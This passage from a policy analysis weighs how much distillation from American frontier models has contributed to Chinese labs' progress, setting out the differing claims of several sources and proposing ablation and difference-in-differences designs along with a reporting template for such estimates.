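The gaps are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has an index score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model in Epoch AI's data to pass that score, in November 2025, so the gap is five months. But Epoch AI's interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If K2.6's score were at the bottom of that interval, the comparison would be with GPT-5 and the gap would be more than eight months, while at the top there would be no gap, because no American model had yet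 scored higher. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because of errors common to all the scores, but it's still likely to be months. If teacher data saves around five months, the saving is about as large as the error in measuring the gap.

Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. CNAS points out that this could equally be because programming skill is easy to distill or because Chinese companies chose to invest in the skills that customers pay for. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, so the pattern of strengths doesn't show how much distillation contributed any more than the overall gap does.

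### What each side is claiming

Much of the disagreement comes from people making claims about different quantities. For example, CNAS quotes the finding in the White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4) that entities mostly based in China run "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports a more specific argument by the memorandum's author, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios. He wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This claim is about the money saved in reaching an equal score, and the products' real capability could still be lower.

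| Source | Claim | Closest quantity |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Faster and larger gains than a laboratory would make independently | Removal effect and time saved |
| NSTM-4 | Similar scores on selected benchmarks for far less money | Cost saved at an equal score |
| Anthropic | Rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on American models | Share of the total gain |
| Epoch AI | A several-fold saving, probably less than tenfold | Compute-equivalent gain |
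| Lambert | Helpful, but not crucial and becoming less important | Share of the post-training gain |

These claims can all be true. A teacher might save a laboratory three-quarters of its compute and account for a fifth of its post-training gain, while losing access to that teacher might leave the laboratory only five months behind.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the September advisory used the phrase "critical core" for distillation. This phrase is harder to interpret. It could mean a very large removal effect, or it could describe the companies' plans without implying any particular gain. MeriTalk gives the advisory's figures as billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures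 do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Cheung's article is similarly ambiguous. Its summary calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models, but its conclusion says that the role of Western models is "not decisive".

Two disagreements remain once the quantities are sorted out. The first is about how teacher data interacts with RL. CNAS thinks the two reinforce each other. A model that has learned from a stronger one can solve more of the problems it meets in RL, so it learns from harder examples, and its improved answers can go into the next model's pretraining. If so, losing the teacher would reduce capability by more than the teacher's direct contribution, and the loss would grow from one model to the next.

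Lambert expects the opposite trend. A stronger model's answers can't replace the student's own attempts in RL, and RL's contribution to final performance has grown. He thinks teacher data matters most when a laboratory enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. Some other developers of open models go further and think that losing all access to teacher data would do little harm, because RL needs only a few initial successes. A laboratory can get these by sampling many attempts from its own model and fine-tuning on the correct ones.

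A rough calculation shows when that would work. Suppose a laboratory wants a million correct solutions, each attempt takes 5,000 tokens, and its model succeeds on 1% of attempts. It must generate 100 million attempts, or 500 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about a third of the computing that training on one does, so the total equals about 170 billion tokens of training, or 0.6% of a pretraining run as long as Microsoft's. If the model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, the laboratory needs a thousand times as much computing, which is more than five such pretraining runs. A teacher is then very hard to replace by sampling alone. Both sides could therefore be right about different tasks. A follower would lose little without a teacher for school mathematics, but could lose a lot for research physics or long tasks with software tools. The calculation leaves out the work of checking the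 answers, which is small in mathematics but may be large elsewhere.

The second disagreement is about how quickly a laboratory could find another source of data. CNAS notes that China has few companies that sell expert-written data and training environments, and infers that its laboratories may depend on distillation instead. Interconnected, a different newsletter from Lambert's Interconnects, makes the same observation after its author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories. One team had tried local data vendors and found the quality poor. But the author expects demand to solve this problem, since selling data takes little technology, and expects a cut-off to be a temporary setback. CNAS is describing the replacement effect in the short run, while Interconnected is describing it after a domestic industry has had time to grow.

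Interconnected also predicts that independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax would suffer most without distillation, because they lack the usage data that Alibaba or ByteDance gets from its other businesses. The accusation against Alibaba, apparently made public after the post was written, is some evidence against this, because the largest alleged campaign came from a company with plenty of its own data. It doesn't refute the prediction, since Alibaba could use Claude heavily because it was cheap and still manage well without it.

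### When companies tightened access

A cut-off of teacher data would be the closest thing to a real ablation that outsiders could observe, but none so far seems to have been complete. American laboratories tightened their controls after DeepSeek's early distillation, but Chinese companies kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries in other countries, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report that ASIS describes. Anthropic said in February that it had strengthened its checks on the types of account that distillers most often exploited. The campaign it attributes to Alibaba began two months later and involved more exchanges in 45 days than the three earlier campaigns combined.

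The legal barriers are also limited. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune that existing export controls do not cover unauthorized distillation. Lawfare, which covers national security law, reports that the government planned in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist but did not follow through. None of these accounts includes a measured change in any Chinese model's scores after access became harder. Chinese laboratories seem to have kept their access to American teacher models, so their continued progress since February is weak evidence of what would happen without it.

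If a cut-off did take hold, an analyst could compare the laboratories that lost access with similar ones that had never relied on it. Suppose a cut-off laboratory had been gaining 10 points per model generation on agent coding and then gained 4, while the comparison laboratory went from 10 to 8. The estimated effect of the cut-off is

$$(4-10) - (8-10) = -4 \text{ points per generation}$$

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that slowed both laboratories, such as a benchmark becoming harder to improve on. The design works only if the two laboratories would otherwise have improved at the same rate and the comparison laboratory didn't also lose a resource. The measured effect would be smaller if the cut-off laboratory switched to a Chinese model that had already learned from Claude, but it would still be the right effect for a government to know, since the same substitution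 would happen under any real policy.

The tests should run on downloaded weights where possible. According to ClawBeat's summary of Anthropic's disclosures, some operators silently sent their own customers' requests to Claude. An evaluator who tested such a service through its website could attribute Claude's score to the student.

CNAS suggests another approach that doesn't depend on a cut-off, which is to run controlled distillation experiments at several scales. The results would provide reference points, though they might not transfer exactly to frontier models. A direct test on a Chinese frontier model would require the laboratory's baseline model, its private data and the distilled data, plus training runs that CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

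### A reporting template

To use an estimate of a teacher's contribution, a reader needs to know what the number refers to and how much it could change. Six entries are enough to show this, and the table gives them for the invented laboratory and for Epoch AI's estimate from the R1 experiment.

| Entry | Invented laboratory | R1's answers in Qwen2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Teacher data's Shapley share of the gain | Pretraining compute saved by adding teacher data |
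| Baseline | Pretrained model, score 20 | Models of the same family without R1's answers |
| Scale | Percentage points on one benchmark | Multiple of compute, separately for GPQA Diamond and MATH |
| Known cells | Pretrained 20, W+T 50, W+R 50, W+T+R 70 | Distilled models of several sizes, none with further RL |
| Range | 13–60% | Several-fold on GPQA Diamond, several orders of magnitude on MATH |
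| Assumptions | No stage lowers the score, and W+R comes from the same laboratory | Visible reasoning stands in for hidden reasoning, and the saving carries over to larger models |

The range should follow from the known cells and the assumptions, so that a reader who rejects an assumption can recalculate the range. If a comparison uses another company's model, the analyst should note this in the entry for known cells and give a margin, as with the 7–67% range above. An analyst who also reports the removal or replacement effect should fill in a separate column for each, because a single score can determine one effect exactly but barely narrow the range for another.

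Most public claims about Chinese laboratories would leave several rows empty. The phrase "critical core" doesn't specify a baseline, scale or range. Anthropic's phrase "in significant part" implies a share of a gain but doesn't specify the starting point of that gain. Lambert's view that distillation isn't crucial is more clearly about post-training, but it doesn't include a number either. Filling in the rows might not resolve the disagreement, but it would show whether the two sides disagree about the same quantity.
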